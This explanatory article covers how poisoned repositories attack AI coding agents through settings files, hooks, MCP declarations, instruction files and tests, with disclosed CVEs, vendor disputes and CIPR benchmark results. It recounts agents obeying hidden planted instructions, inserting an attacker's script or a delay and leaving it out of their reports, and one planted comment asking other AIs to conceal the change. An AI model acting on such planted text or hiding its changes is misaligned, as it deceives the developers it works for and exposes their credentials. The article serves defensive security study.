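# Poisoned development environments and AI coding agents

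## What does a coding agent trust in a development environment?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agents in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. Ordinary software called a harness loads the model's instructions, offers it tools and enforces its permissions. The model and harness operate inside a development environment, which holds the project's source code and the settings, build scripts, tests and third-party packages that programmers need to run it.

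An attacker poisons a development environment by planting material in it that makes the agent, or the machine it runs on, act for the attacker. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents in deliberately poisoned projects. They assumed an attacker who can change any file in a repository (a project's files and their recorded history), either through a pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review and accept) or by taking over a contributor's account. The attacker does not know what victims will ask their agents to do or how they have set up their machines, and must succeed before somebody notices the change.

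Programmers ran strangers' code long before coding agents existed, but an agent also reads ordinary prose and may act on it, often with nobody watching each command.

### An ordinary session

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug in an open-source library. The first step is to clone the repository, which copies it to the developer's machine. The maintainers wrote part of the repository, and outside contributors wrote the rest. Ordinarily, the model has not yet read any of the copied files, and the machine has not run any of them.

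According to *Workspace Trust*, a page in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code documentation, the editor opens unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode, which disables agents and limits the terminal, debugging, extensions and some settings. Restricted Mode also blocks tasks, which are commands the editor can run for the developer. Task definitions are stored in a settings folder inside the repository, so everyone who clones the project receives them. Some project settings also name a program for the editor to run. The developer's machine can therefore execute what contributors wrote without the model reading any of it.

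Whether a project's settings take effect depends on a trust decision. In Claude Code, accepting the trust prompt activates the project's own list of commands that the agent may run without asking, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. Claude Code shows the prompt only in interactive sessions, so a run started by a script goes ahead without it. Anthropic tells users to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run on their machine.

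Trusting a project can let its code run immediately. In Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), researchers trusted test projects in Codex and Claude Code, and project code ran before they had typed a request. In Codex, the cause was the project's configuration for an MCP server, a program that offers an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. In Claude Code, it was the project's environment settings. Neither case needed a response from the model or an approved shell command. Codex applies a stricter check to hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads a project's hooks only if the user trusts the project, and it then asks the user to review each hook's exact definition. Datadog Security Labs pointed out that this review does not establish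 that the scripts a hook calls are safe.

Next the harness loads the instruction files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md with guidance on how to build the project, which conventions to follow, and where things are. Codex reads them before doing any work. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it goes from the top of the repository down to the current folder, takes at most one file from each folder along the way, and joins them in that order. Claude Code loads some instruction files at the start and others only when the agent opens a file in the same subfolder. The model reads these files, and anyone whose change the maintainers accepted may have written them. The developer types the request to fix the bug only after these startup steps.

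To fix it, the agent needs a working copy of the library, so it installs the dependencies, which are the outside packages the library relies on. The developer doesn't know the people who wrote them, and often the library's maintainers don't either, because packages depend on further packages. Installation can run setup scripts, so some of the code these strangers wrote executes on the machine. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* gives this as a reason for asking about trust before even a security scan, since the scanner may call a package manager such as npm or pip, which may execute code from the project.

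The agent then runs the tests, which are programs written by contributors to the library. The machine executes them, and the model reads whatever they print. The request largely determines which files the agent uses. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a request to set up the project led the agent to a poisoned configuration file, while requests to run tests, fix a bug or add a feature led it to a poisoned test file.

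After fixing the bug, the agent commits the change to the repository's history. The committed changes come from the agent and from any program that ran while it worked. Git, which keeps this history, can run its own hooks, so Claude Code asks the user before running a command that moves to another folder and runs git there.

Finally the developer pushes the commit to the shared repository, which starts the continuous integration (CI) pipeline. Its automated jobs build, test and publish code on a machine called a runner, which executes job definitions and code written by contributors. Outsiders can try to reach this stage directly. On 27 February 2026, Datadog received an alert about a malicious pull request opened seconds earlier against a scanner whose code the company had recently made public. If the pipeline publishes a release, that release becomes a dependency in someone else's session.

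### Three routes

A planted file can affect the machine in three ways. On the *settings route*, a tool executes something in the project's configuration without involving the model, such as an editor task, a hook, or an MCP server that starts with the session. On the *reading route*, the model follows instructions in the project's text. On the *task route*, the agent runs the project's own code, such as setup scripts and tests, because the user's task requires it.

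A file's appearance doesn't show whether the model will read its contents before any commands in it run. Datadog Security Labs had found earlier in the same series that commands inside a project's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for an agent, could run before the model saw the text.

Attacks on the reading route are called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker writes a file and waits for an agent to open it, instead of typing into the chat.

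Only the reading route depends on deceiving the model, which mistakes the attacker's words for legitimate instructions. On the settings route, the harness or the editor starts the program before the model has produced any output. On the task route, the model correctly understands that the user wants it to run the tests, but the tests themselves are harmful. If anyone has a false belief about the repository in that case, it is the user.

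A better model therefore cannot close all three routes. A model that never obeyed a planted instruction would close the reading route but leave the settings route open. On the task route, a careful model could stop some attacks by reading the test files first and refusing to run them. To stop them all, it would have to read everything about to run, including packages, and recognise what each part does. In half of their test cases, Zhu and colleagues put the malicious script deeper in the repository, so that the file the agent was likely to open contained only a call to it. For full protection on the settings and task routes, users depend on controls outside the model over what the harness starts by itself and what a running program can reach. A sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) can limit the latter.

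### Instructions and data in one context window

In conventional software, a program can send a database a command and the user's input separately, so that the database treats the input as a value even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model works from a context window, which is one continuous stretch of text. According to Zhu and colleagues, the harness combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the skills and rules, and the user's request into one initial prompt, and the agent then repeatedly calls the model and interacts with its environment. File contents and command output are added to the same stretch of text as the agent works.

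Harnesses mark the parts of a model's input with delimiters and speaker labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these markings useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, since commands and untrusted documents both reach the model as natural language. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view of the usual countermeasures: detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and highlighting which text is data. In its analysis, they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction built in. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf.

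The cause is that models use the same step, called embedding, to turn both instructions and data into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between the two. Training can still make successful attacks rarer, and other designs are possible. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data so that they differ from those of instructions throughout the model. Models built this way distinguished instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

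Even a clean separation between instructions and data would leave a problem specific to coding agents. Someone would have to decide which side a project's instruction file belongs on, since its purpose is to instruct. According to Anthropic's documentation on instruction files, Claude Code delivers the file's contents as a user message after the system prompt, so a contributor's sentence arrives in the same form as the developer's own. The developer also cannot rely on the file to enforce rules, because Anthropic describes its contents as context that the model tries to follow, without a guarantee of strict compliance. Rules that must hold belong in the harness's permission settings, which apply whatever the model decides.

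### What the agent inherits from its user

All three routes end in a process on a machine, and the damage depends on what that process can access. By default, it can access much of what the user can. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that agents change files, run programs and act on outside services with whatever access their session has, and that credentials apply wherever the tools run.

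In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. However, Anthropic warns in its security documentation that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Rules that forbid reading a given file apply to the harness's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file directly. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, reported that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the user's computer, however it was configured.

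Those files include access tokens, strings that let a program act as the user on services such as GitHub. Microsoft advises users to check which tokens a process can still use inside a sandbox. Agents also need network access to download packages, and the sandbox for Microsoft's Copilot agent allows outbound connections by default. A process with access to files, tokens and the network can find a secret and send it away. Zhu and colleagues made this the attacker's goal and counted an attack as successful when a planted secret reached a mock server.

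Approval prompts limit what an agent inherits less than they seem to. A developer who allows the command that runs the test suite also allows everything the tests do, but the prompt shows only the command. In many sessions, nobody is asked for approval. Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews actions instead of the user. An agent doesn't have to inherit everything, though. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, the user's GitHub credentials never enter the machine where the agent works, which instead holds a short-lived credential for that session.

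### Earlier attacks on trusted tools

The worry about trusting one's tools is decades older than language models. Thompson (1984) gave an example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. His compiler had two hidden additions. One detected the source of the Unix login program and inserted a password known to the attacker. The other detected the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions again. Once the altered compiler was in use, Thompson could delete every trace of the additions from its source, and each new version compiled with it would still contain them. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he concluded. A reviewer, human or model, who reads only the source would miss this kind of flaw.

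In December 2020, it became public that attackers had placed malware on the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network monitoring software. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how it worked. The malware checked every second for a compilation of the Orion product, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original when the compilation ended. Before the swap, it compared file fingerprints to avoid causing a failed build that would alert the developers. The backdoor went out in Orion's update packages, and a few hundred customers then received further malware, according to SecurityWeek. The developers' source file was clean before and after each build. Provenance records, which state the source and process used to build a piece of software, address this gap between the code people review and the program they install.

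## How do project files, settings and build scripts steer an agent?

Teams commit settings to a repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same formatting rules, build commands and extra agent tools without setting them up by hand. Anything an attacker adds to those files also reaches everyone who clones the repository.

The files differ in when they take effect and in what the user approves beforehand. The table shows the usual arrangement, though products vary.

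| Surface | What teams use it for | When it takes effect | What the user approves | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and rules files | Coding conventions, architecture, build steps | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens a nearby file | The folder, not the text | Reading |
| Hooks | Formatting code after an edit, blocking changes to sensitive files | At set moments in a session | The folder; in Codex, also each hook's definition | Settings |
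| MCP server declarations | Giving everyone's agent the same databases and services | At the start of a session | The folder, and in some cases each server | Settings |
| Editor tasks and settings | Starting a development server, choosing which programs the editor uses | When the folder opens, or when the editor needs the program | The folder | Settings |
| Install and build scripts | Fetching dependencies, compiling code | When the developer or agent installs or builds | The command, not the scripts behind it | Task |
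| Test suites | Checking that the code works | When the developer or agent runs the tests | The command, not the tests | Task, and reading through the output |

### Instructions that reviewers cannot see

Developers write instruction files themselves or copy them from public collections. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security showed that such a file could contain instructions that reviewers would not notice (Karliner, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*). Its researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor, an AI code editor, that looked like ordinary advice about HTML, the language of web pages, but also contained Unicode characters that screens do not display and models read as text. These hidden instructions were to add a script from the attacker's website, supposedly for security reasons, and not to mention it. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple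 web page, it included the script and left it out of its reply. SC Media reported that GitHub's assistant Copilot did the same.

Pillar demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate, and it used models from early 2025, so a current agent may well refuse. Better models would not help human reviewers, though, because the characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests. Once maintainers accepted the file, it would affect every later session on the project, and often sessions on copies of the project.

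Cursor told Pillar on 6 March 2025 that users were responsible for the risk, and it kept to this position after a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's reply has some merit, because anyone who read the finished page could have found the added script. Karliner objected that developers come to trust such tools and stop checking closely. Since 1 May 2025, GitHub's website has warned readers when a file contains hidden Unicode. The warning does not help someone who reads the change in another program, and it cannot flag a harmful instruction written in plain words.

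### Programs that start with the session

Hooks exist because models do not reliably follow rules. Anthropic's hooks reference lists events that occur once per session, once per turn and on every tool call, and a team can attach a command to any of them. Claude Code reads hook definitions from a settings file in the repository, so anyone who can commit to the project can add a hook.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point, tested what can happen when someone opens a stranger's project. They gave a test repository a session-start hook that opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for an attack. Claude Code showed its trust dialog, with a notice that it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting another prompt before any command ran, but the calculator opened at once. Anthropic received the report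 on 21 July 2025 and by 26 August had settled on a fix, a more explicit warning in the dialog.

The researchers then turned to MCP servers. Claude Code has to start a local server to find out which tools it offers, and starting it runs whatever command the project's declaration contains. The improved dialog warned about this, but a project's settings could approve servers in advance so that each team member didn't have to. When Donenfeld and Vanunu committed such settings to their test repository, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they could answer it.

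This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The hook finding has a separate advisory, and the difference matters to the argument over responsibility because the hook ran after the user had accepted the dialog, while the MCP server ran before. According to *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, and users with automatic updates received the fix.

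Donenfeld and Vanunu also found that a project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent requests meant for the model, and that Claude Code began sending them before the user had answered the dialog. Each request included the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. With such a key, the researchers could read, delete and add files in a workspace that several developers shared, so an attack could harm colleagues who had never opened the repository. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in December 2025.

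Researchers kept finding ways around the dialog. The code-analysis company Sonar logged what Claude Code opened and ran before the user had agreed to anything, and found a case involving a project's git configuration, which it describes in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*. According to *CVE-2026-40068* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on an unchecked git file when deciding whether the user had trusted a folder. A malicious repository could supply that file and be treated as trusted because the user had trusted another project.

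All these flaws let a project act before the user had agreed. *TrustFall*, published in May 2026 by the AI security company Adversa AI, covers what happens after the user agrees. Adversa tested the command-line versions of Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot. In all four, accepting the folder was enough to start MCP servers that the project had declared and approved for itself, and "yes" was the preselected answer. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name before the user decided. Cursor warned about MCP servers in general, while Claude Code and Copilot asked only about the folder.

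Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's MCP file could execute code and let the user trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. The dialog that replaced it tells users less, asking, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Adversa compared this with the setting that turns off Claude Code's permission prompts. If a project tries to use that setting, the user gets a red warning with refusal preselected. A project that approved its own MCP servers triggered no such warning, although a server starts without any decision by the model and can read any file the user can. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that extra protection on one does not mean a boundary is missing on the other.

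Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for the servers in a project's MCP file, with exceptions for some sessions. Adversa's attack depended on settings that approved these servers in advance.

The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar flaw, CVE-2025-61260, which made Codex run the commands in MCP declarations at startup without asking the user. Datadog Security Labs tested a newer version of Codex, which ran them only after the user had trusted the project.

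### Approval that outlasts what the user approved

A trust decision applies to a folder, whose contents can change later. *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), by the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs, describes an open-source maintainer who reasonably trusts the project's own repository and starts using Claude Code there. Months later, a stranger opens a pull request offering a bug fix. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch (a parallel version of the project) to review it and opens Claude Code for help. If the branch contains a new MCP declaration, the command in that declaration runs before the maintainer types anything. Immersive found that the command ran even when the user was not signed in to Claude Code.

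Anthropic answered that the product was working as designed. Under its security model, trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and everything the user later checks out there, including other branches. The company pointed out that Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust works the same way.

Immersive accepted the comparison but argued that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone opens against it. The objection is a good one for pull requests, because maintainers look at them to decide whether to accept them, and here inspecting a change puts it into effect. The maintainer has not been careless, since they chose only to trust their own project.

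Immersive proposed that the harness record a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, for each file that can start a program. At every launch, the harness would compare the hashes and, if any file had changed, withdraw trust and tell the user which one. Immersive conceded that an attacker already on the machine could alter the stored hashes, and that some users would click through the new prompts. Codex's review of hook definitions is a similar but narrower check.

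The same pattern has counted as a vulnerability in another product, Cursor (CVE-2025-54136). An attacker could commit a harmless MCP declaration to a shared repository and later replace its command, which then ran on colleagues' machines. Vendors therefore have no settled rule on whether approval should remain valid after the approved item changes.

According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a team can set Claude Code to run a command when another program modifies settings or skills files during a session. That would help the team log such changes, but it would miss any made before the session begins, such as when a maintainer switches branches and then opens Claude Code.

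### Agents that can write their own settings

Editor configuration is older than coding agents, and its designers assumed that a person would write it. Developers use tasks to start a development server or rebuild the project when they open the folder. Once the user trusts the folder, these tasks can run automatically if the editor's settings allow it. Other settings, such as the paths to git and to the program that checks a file for errors, take effect only when the editor uses them.

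An agent with permission to edit the project can usually edit these files too. The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months studying the consequences and in December 2025 disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with building and testing tools.) The vulnerabilities affected Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie and others, and 24 received CVE numbers. Marzouk told The Hacker News that the attacks worked in some form against every AI editor tested.

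The attacks followed a common sequence. The agent first read planted instructions, which could be in the repository, a web page the user had pasted, or data from an MCP server. It then made a change that needed no approval. Finally, an ordinary feature of the editor acted on the change and leaked data or ran a program. In one group of cases, the agent read a sensitive file and wrote a file in JSON, a common data format, that referred to a format description on the attacker's server. The editor leaked the sensitive data when it fetched the description. In another group, the agent changed the setting that names one of the editor's helper programs, so that the editor ran the attacker's program instead.

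These attacks combine the reading route with the settings route. The model only has to edit a text file, a routine task for coding agents, and the editor then carries out the attack. A filter that checks the agent's actions for dangerous commands would not find any. In the cases that ended in running code, the agent had to be able to write files without approval, but The Hacker News reported that this was the default for files inside the project. According to Marzouk, vendors had treated the editor's features as safe because they had been there for years, and had not reconsidered them when they added an agent that could act by itself.

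Vendors responded unevenly. Anthropic addressed the cases in Claude Code with a security warning. The leak through JSON files received CVE numbers in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie, but not in Copilot or Amazon's editor Kiro.

Protecting a list of sensitive files is an obvious remedy but easy to get wrong. Cursor's check mishandled upper- and lower-case letters in file names, which let an attacker bypass the protection (CVE-2025-59944). In Claude Code, a program inside the sandbox could create a missing settings file, and the file's hooks then ran outside the sandbox at the next start (CVE-2026-25725).

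Adversa preferred a rule under which settings that let new programs run would count only if they came from the user's own configuration or an administrator's, both of which are outside the repository. Claude Code already ignores several sensitive settings in a project's shared configuration. Adversa recommended that it also ignore them in a second settings file inside the project, which is meant for one developer's personal preferences. An attacker can commit that file too, and its settings override those in the shared file.

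### Code that runs because the task needs it

Install scripts, build scripts and tests have no trust dialog of their own, and an agent usually has to run them to do what the user asked. Two disclosures show what can happen when it does.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack staged by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The target was a small Go program that printed a greeting and relied on a library the team had made malicious. A developer asked Codex, running in a cloud container without internet access, to change the greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was in a Codex container and wrote a new AGENTS.md file, which Codex took for the project's instructions. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention it in the pull request summary. It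 also left a code comment asking any other AI that summarised the change to leave out the delay.

So the attack began on the task route and continued on the reading route. A reviewer of the repository would never have seen the instructions, because the file was created during the build and was not part of the project's recorded history. The delay did appear in the changed code, and a person reading the change line by line would have found it.

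NVIDIA reported the finding to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary malicious dependency. On 19 August it concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than with such a dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment but maintained that the ability to redirect an agent adds something new to supply-chain attacks.

Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, published the second demonstration in June 2026. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The project's notes described a normal installation. Its Python package would not work until someone initialised it, and the error message gave the command for doing so. Claude Code ran that command to clear the error, which started a setup script. The script looked up a record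 in the domain name system (the internet's directory of addresses) and executed the text it found there. This gave the researchers an interactive shell, through which they could run commands remotely with all the developer's access.

Hall and Engelbrecht emphasised that the repository contained no malicious code. The final payload was stored elsewhere, so the attacker could change it at any time without touching the repository. But their claim is less true of the setup script, which was in the repository and executed whatever an outside server returned. An experienced reviewer who opened the script should have seen that as a reason to stop. A scanner looking for known malware would have had less to detect, and the developer saw only two bland lines of output about initialising the platform.

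It is hard to say what the model did wrong. It followed the project's documentation to do what the user had asked, as many people would have done. It could have read the setup script before running it. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. Neither their account nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* includes a reply from Anthropic or mentions a fix. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated the attack on one product and gave no figure for how often it works.

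An attacker can use test suites in both of these ways. The model reads their output, so a failed test can print a suggested fix, and the agent may follow it as Claude Code followed the error message in the 0DIN project.

### Is the user already compromised?

In response to several of these reports, vendors have argued that a user who trusts a malicious repository or installs a malicious dependency has already given the attacker access, so what the agent does next makes little difference. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because programmers' tools have always run project code, and an attacker who can run a program as the user doesn't need to manipulate a model. Vendors also have to set a boundary somewhere, and adding more prompts makes each one less effective because developers who see them many times a week stop reading them.

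This objection is strongest against NVIDIA's finding, because the malicious library was already running in the build and could have altered the source code directly. Using Codex let it fit the change to the surrounding code and leave the change out of the pull request's description. In a container without internet access, the pull request also provided a way to get the change out. These are real advantages, but they depend on a compromise that would be serious even without an agent.

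The 0DIN demonstration is closer. The developer wanted the project running, and a person following the same notes would have ended up with the same shell on the machine. But cloning a repository does no harm by itself, and a person setting up the project might once have read the setup script before running it. Here the developer left that step to Claude Code, probably without thinking of it as a security decision. Calling the machine compromised from the moment of cloning ignores the chance someone still had to prevent it.

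The argument doesn't fit Pillar's rules file well. A text file cannot run anything, so a developer who adds one to an otherwise honest project has not given the attacker control of the machine. But through the agent, an attacker who can only contribute a paragraph of text can write the project's code. Cursor's position is less persuasive because users could not have inspected what they were accepting. GitHub's is stronger because users could at least inspect the resulting code.

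The argument mostly fails against IDEsaster, because it assumes a malicious repository and many of the attacks did not need one. A developer working on their own code, in a folder they had good reason to trust, could paste in a link to a poisoned web page. Marzouk's advice to use AI editors only with trusted projects would not have protected that developer, which is presumably why the advice also covers web sources and MCP servers.

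CVE-2025-59536 is the easiest case to judge, because the project's command ran before the user had trusted anything. Anthropic agreed it was a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic's handling of the hook finding is more awkward for the vendors' position, because it rewrote the warning to make clear what users were agreeing to, even though the user in that case had accepted the dialog. Adversa raised the same complaint about MCP servers in 2026, when the warning no longer had the explicit wording. Anthropic replied that accepting the dialog meant consenting to the project's whole configuration.

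Adversa did not dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary at the trust dialog, but it objected that a reasonable person takes "trust this folder" to refer to the code in the folder, and does not expect programs to start at once with access to keys and files elsewhere on the machine. Adversa's argument is stronger on this point. Gemini CLI's list of servers shows that a vendor can keep a single trust decision and still tell the user what will start.

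The vendors' argument also assumes that a user decides whether to trust the repository, but Claude Code shows no trust prompt in an automated pipeline. When Adversa AI tried its attack on its own pipeline, the project's MCP server started and sent out a planted secret, although nobody had trusted the repository.

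## How often do agents fall for poisoned repositories in tests?

Most of these demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. To measure that, researchers plant attacks in many projects, give an agent ordinary tasks there and count the results. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attack achieved its goal. Some also report an alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent flagged the malicious content or refused to act on it. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent may overlook an attack that fails for an unrelated reason, or notice one only after it has worked.

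In *Your AI, My Shell*, an early study, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models of that time, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their test framework, AIShellJack, placed 314 malicious instructions in rules files. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do after breaking into a system. The researchers let both editors run commands without asking for approval. Across the editors and models, the attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time.

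Those figures are now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the unauthorised command. Some of the commands only gathered information about the machine, so an 84% success rate did not mean that 84% of attacks stole something.

### The CIPR benchmark

CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), published by Zhu and colleagues in August 2026, tests whether everyday habits make an agent easier or harder to exploit. It varies what the user asks for and keeps the attack almost constant, whereas AIShellJack varied the attack.

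The researchers chose 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. They include React, a web framework, and DeepSpeed, a library for training AI models. Each project had a working test suite, a build configuration, and at least one real bug report and one feature request that the maintainers had since closed. The researchers could therefore set the same four tasks for every project: install and run it, run its tests and make sure they pass, fix the bug, and add the feature.

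The researchers worded each request in four ways, one plain and three in styles drawn from developers' own prompts. To find these styles, they collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots that developers had posted on social media, kept 635, and sorted those into 15 styles. They picked three that stood out in a trial run: chatty and vague, very short and indirect, and hurried with typing errors. A language model then rewrote the plain requests in each style without changing the task.

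The researchers also tested the agent in three configurations: with no skills or rules, with ordinary skills collected from GitHub, and with those skills plus security rules. Four tasks, four wordings and three configurations make 48 combinations. The researchers ran each combination once in each of the 20 projects for each of two placements of the malicious code, making 1,920 runs in total.

The main experiment used Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a container where the agent could run any command without approval. Requiring the secret to reach the mock server is a strict measure, since it excludes agents that only intended to run the malicious code. GPT-4o read the record of each run to find alerts. Two people checked 192 of these records and, after settling their disagreements, found 20 alerts. GPT-4o also flagged 20, but three were wrong and it missed three real ones.

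| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate | Task completed | Completed without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Prepare the environment | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the agent ran tests as when it fixed a bug. (The paper's abstract gives a 4.5-fold difference, but these rates give 5.3.) The 95% confidence interval for running tests is 41.1% to 50.0%, far from the intervals for bugs and features. These intervals treat every run as independent, although the 480 runs for each task come from the same 20 projects. They therefore understate the uncertainty about how agents would do in other projects, but probably not by enough to erase a gap this large.

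### Why running tests is the riskiest task

The rate is low for bug fixes mostly because the agent happened not to run the malicious code. It raised an alert in only 1.3% of those runs, so in at least 90% of them the attack failed without an alert. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent fixing a bug inspects and changes selected files, and is less likely to execute the poisoned one.

A user who asks the agent to run the tests is asking it to execute the poisoned file, but the agent can read the file first. In the runs without skills or rules, it opened the file in 72.3% of test runs and 86.4% of setup runs. When it did, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of setup runs, and the agent raised an alert in 11.3% and 35.7%, respectively.

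The researchers conclude that the task changes how the agent interprets what it reads. They compare two runs in axios, a JavaScript library for network requests. When asked to set up the project, the agent read its configuration, noticed a suspicious install command and warned the user before running it. When asked to run the tests, it read a poisoned helper file, took it for ordinary test code, and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without mentioning it.

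This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because when the task changed, the poisoned file also changed from a configuration file to a test file. A strange command in an install script is a well-known warning sign, but test code routinely starts servers and sends network requests, so the agent may find malicious code harder to recognise there, whatever the user asked for. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant the same file and vary only the request.

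The same figures imply that when the agent never opened the malicious file, the attack succeeded in 11 of 22 setup runs and 12 of 44 test runs. These small numbers give only a rough estimate, but they show that the task route can work even when the model never sees the file.

### Warnings that come too late

Telling the agent to be careful did not clearly reduce successful attacks in CIPR. Its security rules included forbidding the agent to execute unverified code and requiring it to ask before making network requests. Adding these rules to the ordinary skills raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate went from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, and it was 22.6% with no skills or rules.

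Zhu and colleagues attribute this to timing. The agent often warned the user while the malicious code was running or after it had finished, when the secret had already left the machine. A late warning does not prevent the theft, but it lets the developer cancel the stolen credentials.

Security rules may have helped more in setup runs than they did on average. In those runs, adding them to the ordinary skills raised the alert rate from about 31% to 43%, and attack success fell from about 26% to 19%. One possible explanation is that agents setting up a project tend to read the configuration before installing anything, so a warning can come in time. With 160 runs in each group, though, the fall in successful attacks could also be chance.

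The researchers recommend that harnesses halt the agent when it raises an alert. That would stop an attack still under way, but not one that had already finished. To address the timing more directly, they also recommend a stronger check of configuration and test files before anything in them runs, with a lighter check for routine code edits.

### Do vague requests make agents safer?

The wording of the request mattered less than the task. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs when the request was worded plainly, 21.1% when it was chatty, 20.5% when it was very short and 26.5% when it was full of typos. Only the very short wording differed significantly from the plain one, and the evidence for that difference was not strong (p = 0.036).

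Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for this drop. In the main results, they suggest that an underspecified request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly, so that it comes across the poisoned file. In their case study, they argue that the agent does less work and stops before it reaches the malicious code. In their example, a keyboard firmware project, the agent used 52 tool calls and six test commands after the plain request, but 37 tool calls and two test commands after the short one.

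The second explanation fits the data better. If the agent had explored more and found more poisoned files, alerts should have increased, but they fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%, and the agent was no more likely to open the poisoned file. It also completed fewer tasks (54.7%, down from 62.3%). The share of runs in which it finished the task without a successful attack was about the same for both wordings, so a developer would gain nothing by being terse.

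### Other agents and models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other agents and models, without skills or rules. Codex did no better with the newer GPT-5.5 (23.0%) than with GPT-5.4 (22.6%). In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the rate with GPT-5.4 was only 7.7%. The same model was about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode, which is a reason to test whole products and not just models.

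Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%, and the researchers call it consistently the most resistant. That is hard to accept because, according to the automated checks in their own records, Claude Code completed no tasks in those 610 runs, while OpenCode completed 20.6%. An agent that stops early or cannot get the project working will run less of the project's code, and therefore less of the attacker's. Claude Code did raise alerts in a fifth of its setup runs, so some of its resistance was probably real, but the experiment does not show how much.

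The completion figures need caution because, for Codex with GPT-5.4 and no skills or rules, the paper gives a rate of 64.3% in one place and 36.8% in another.

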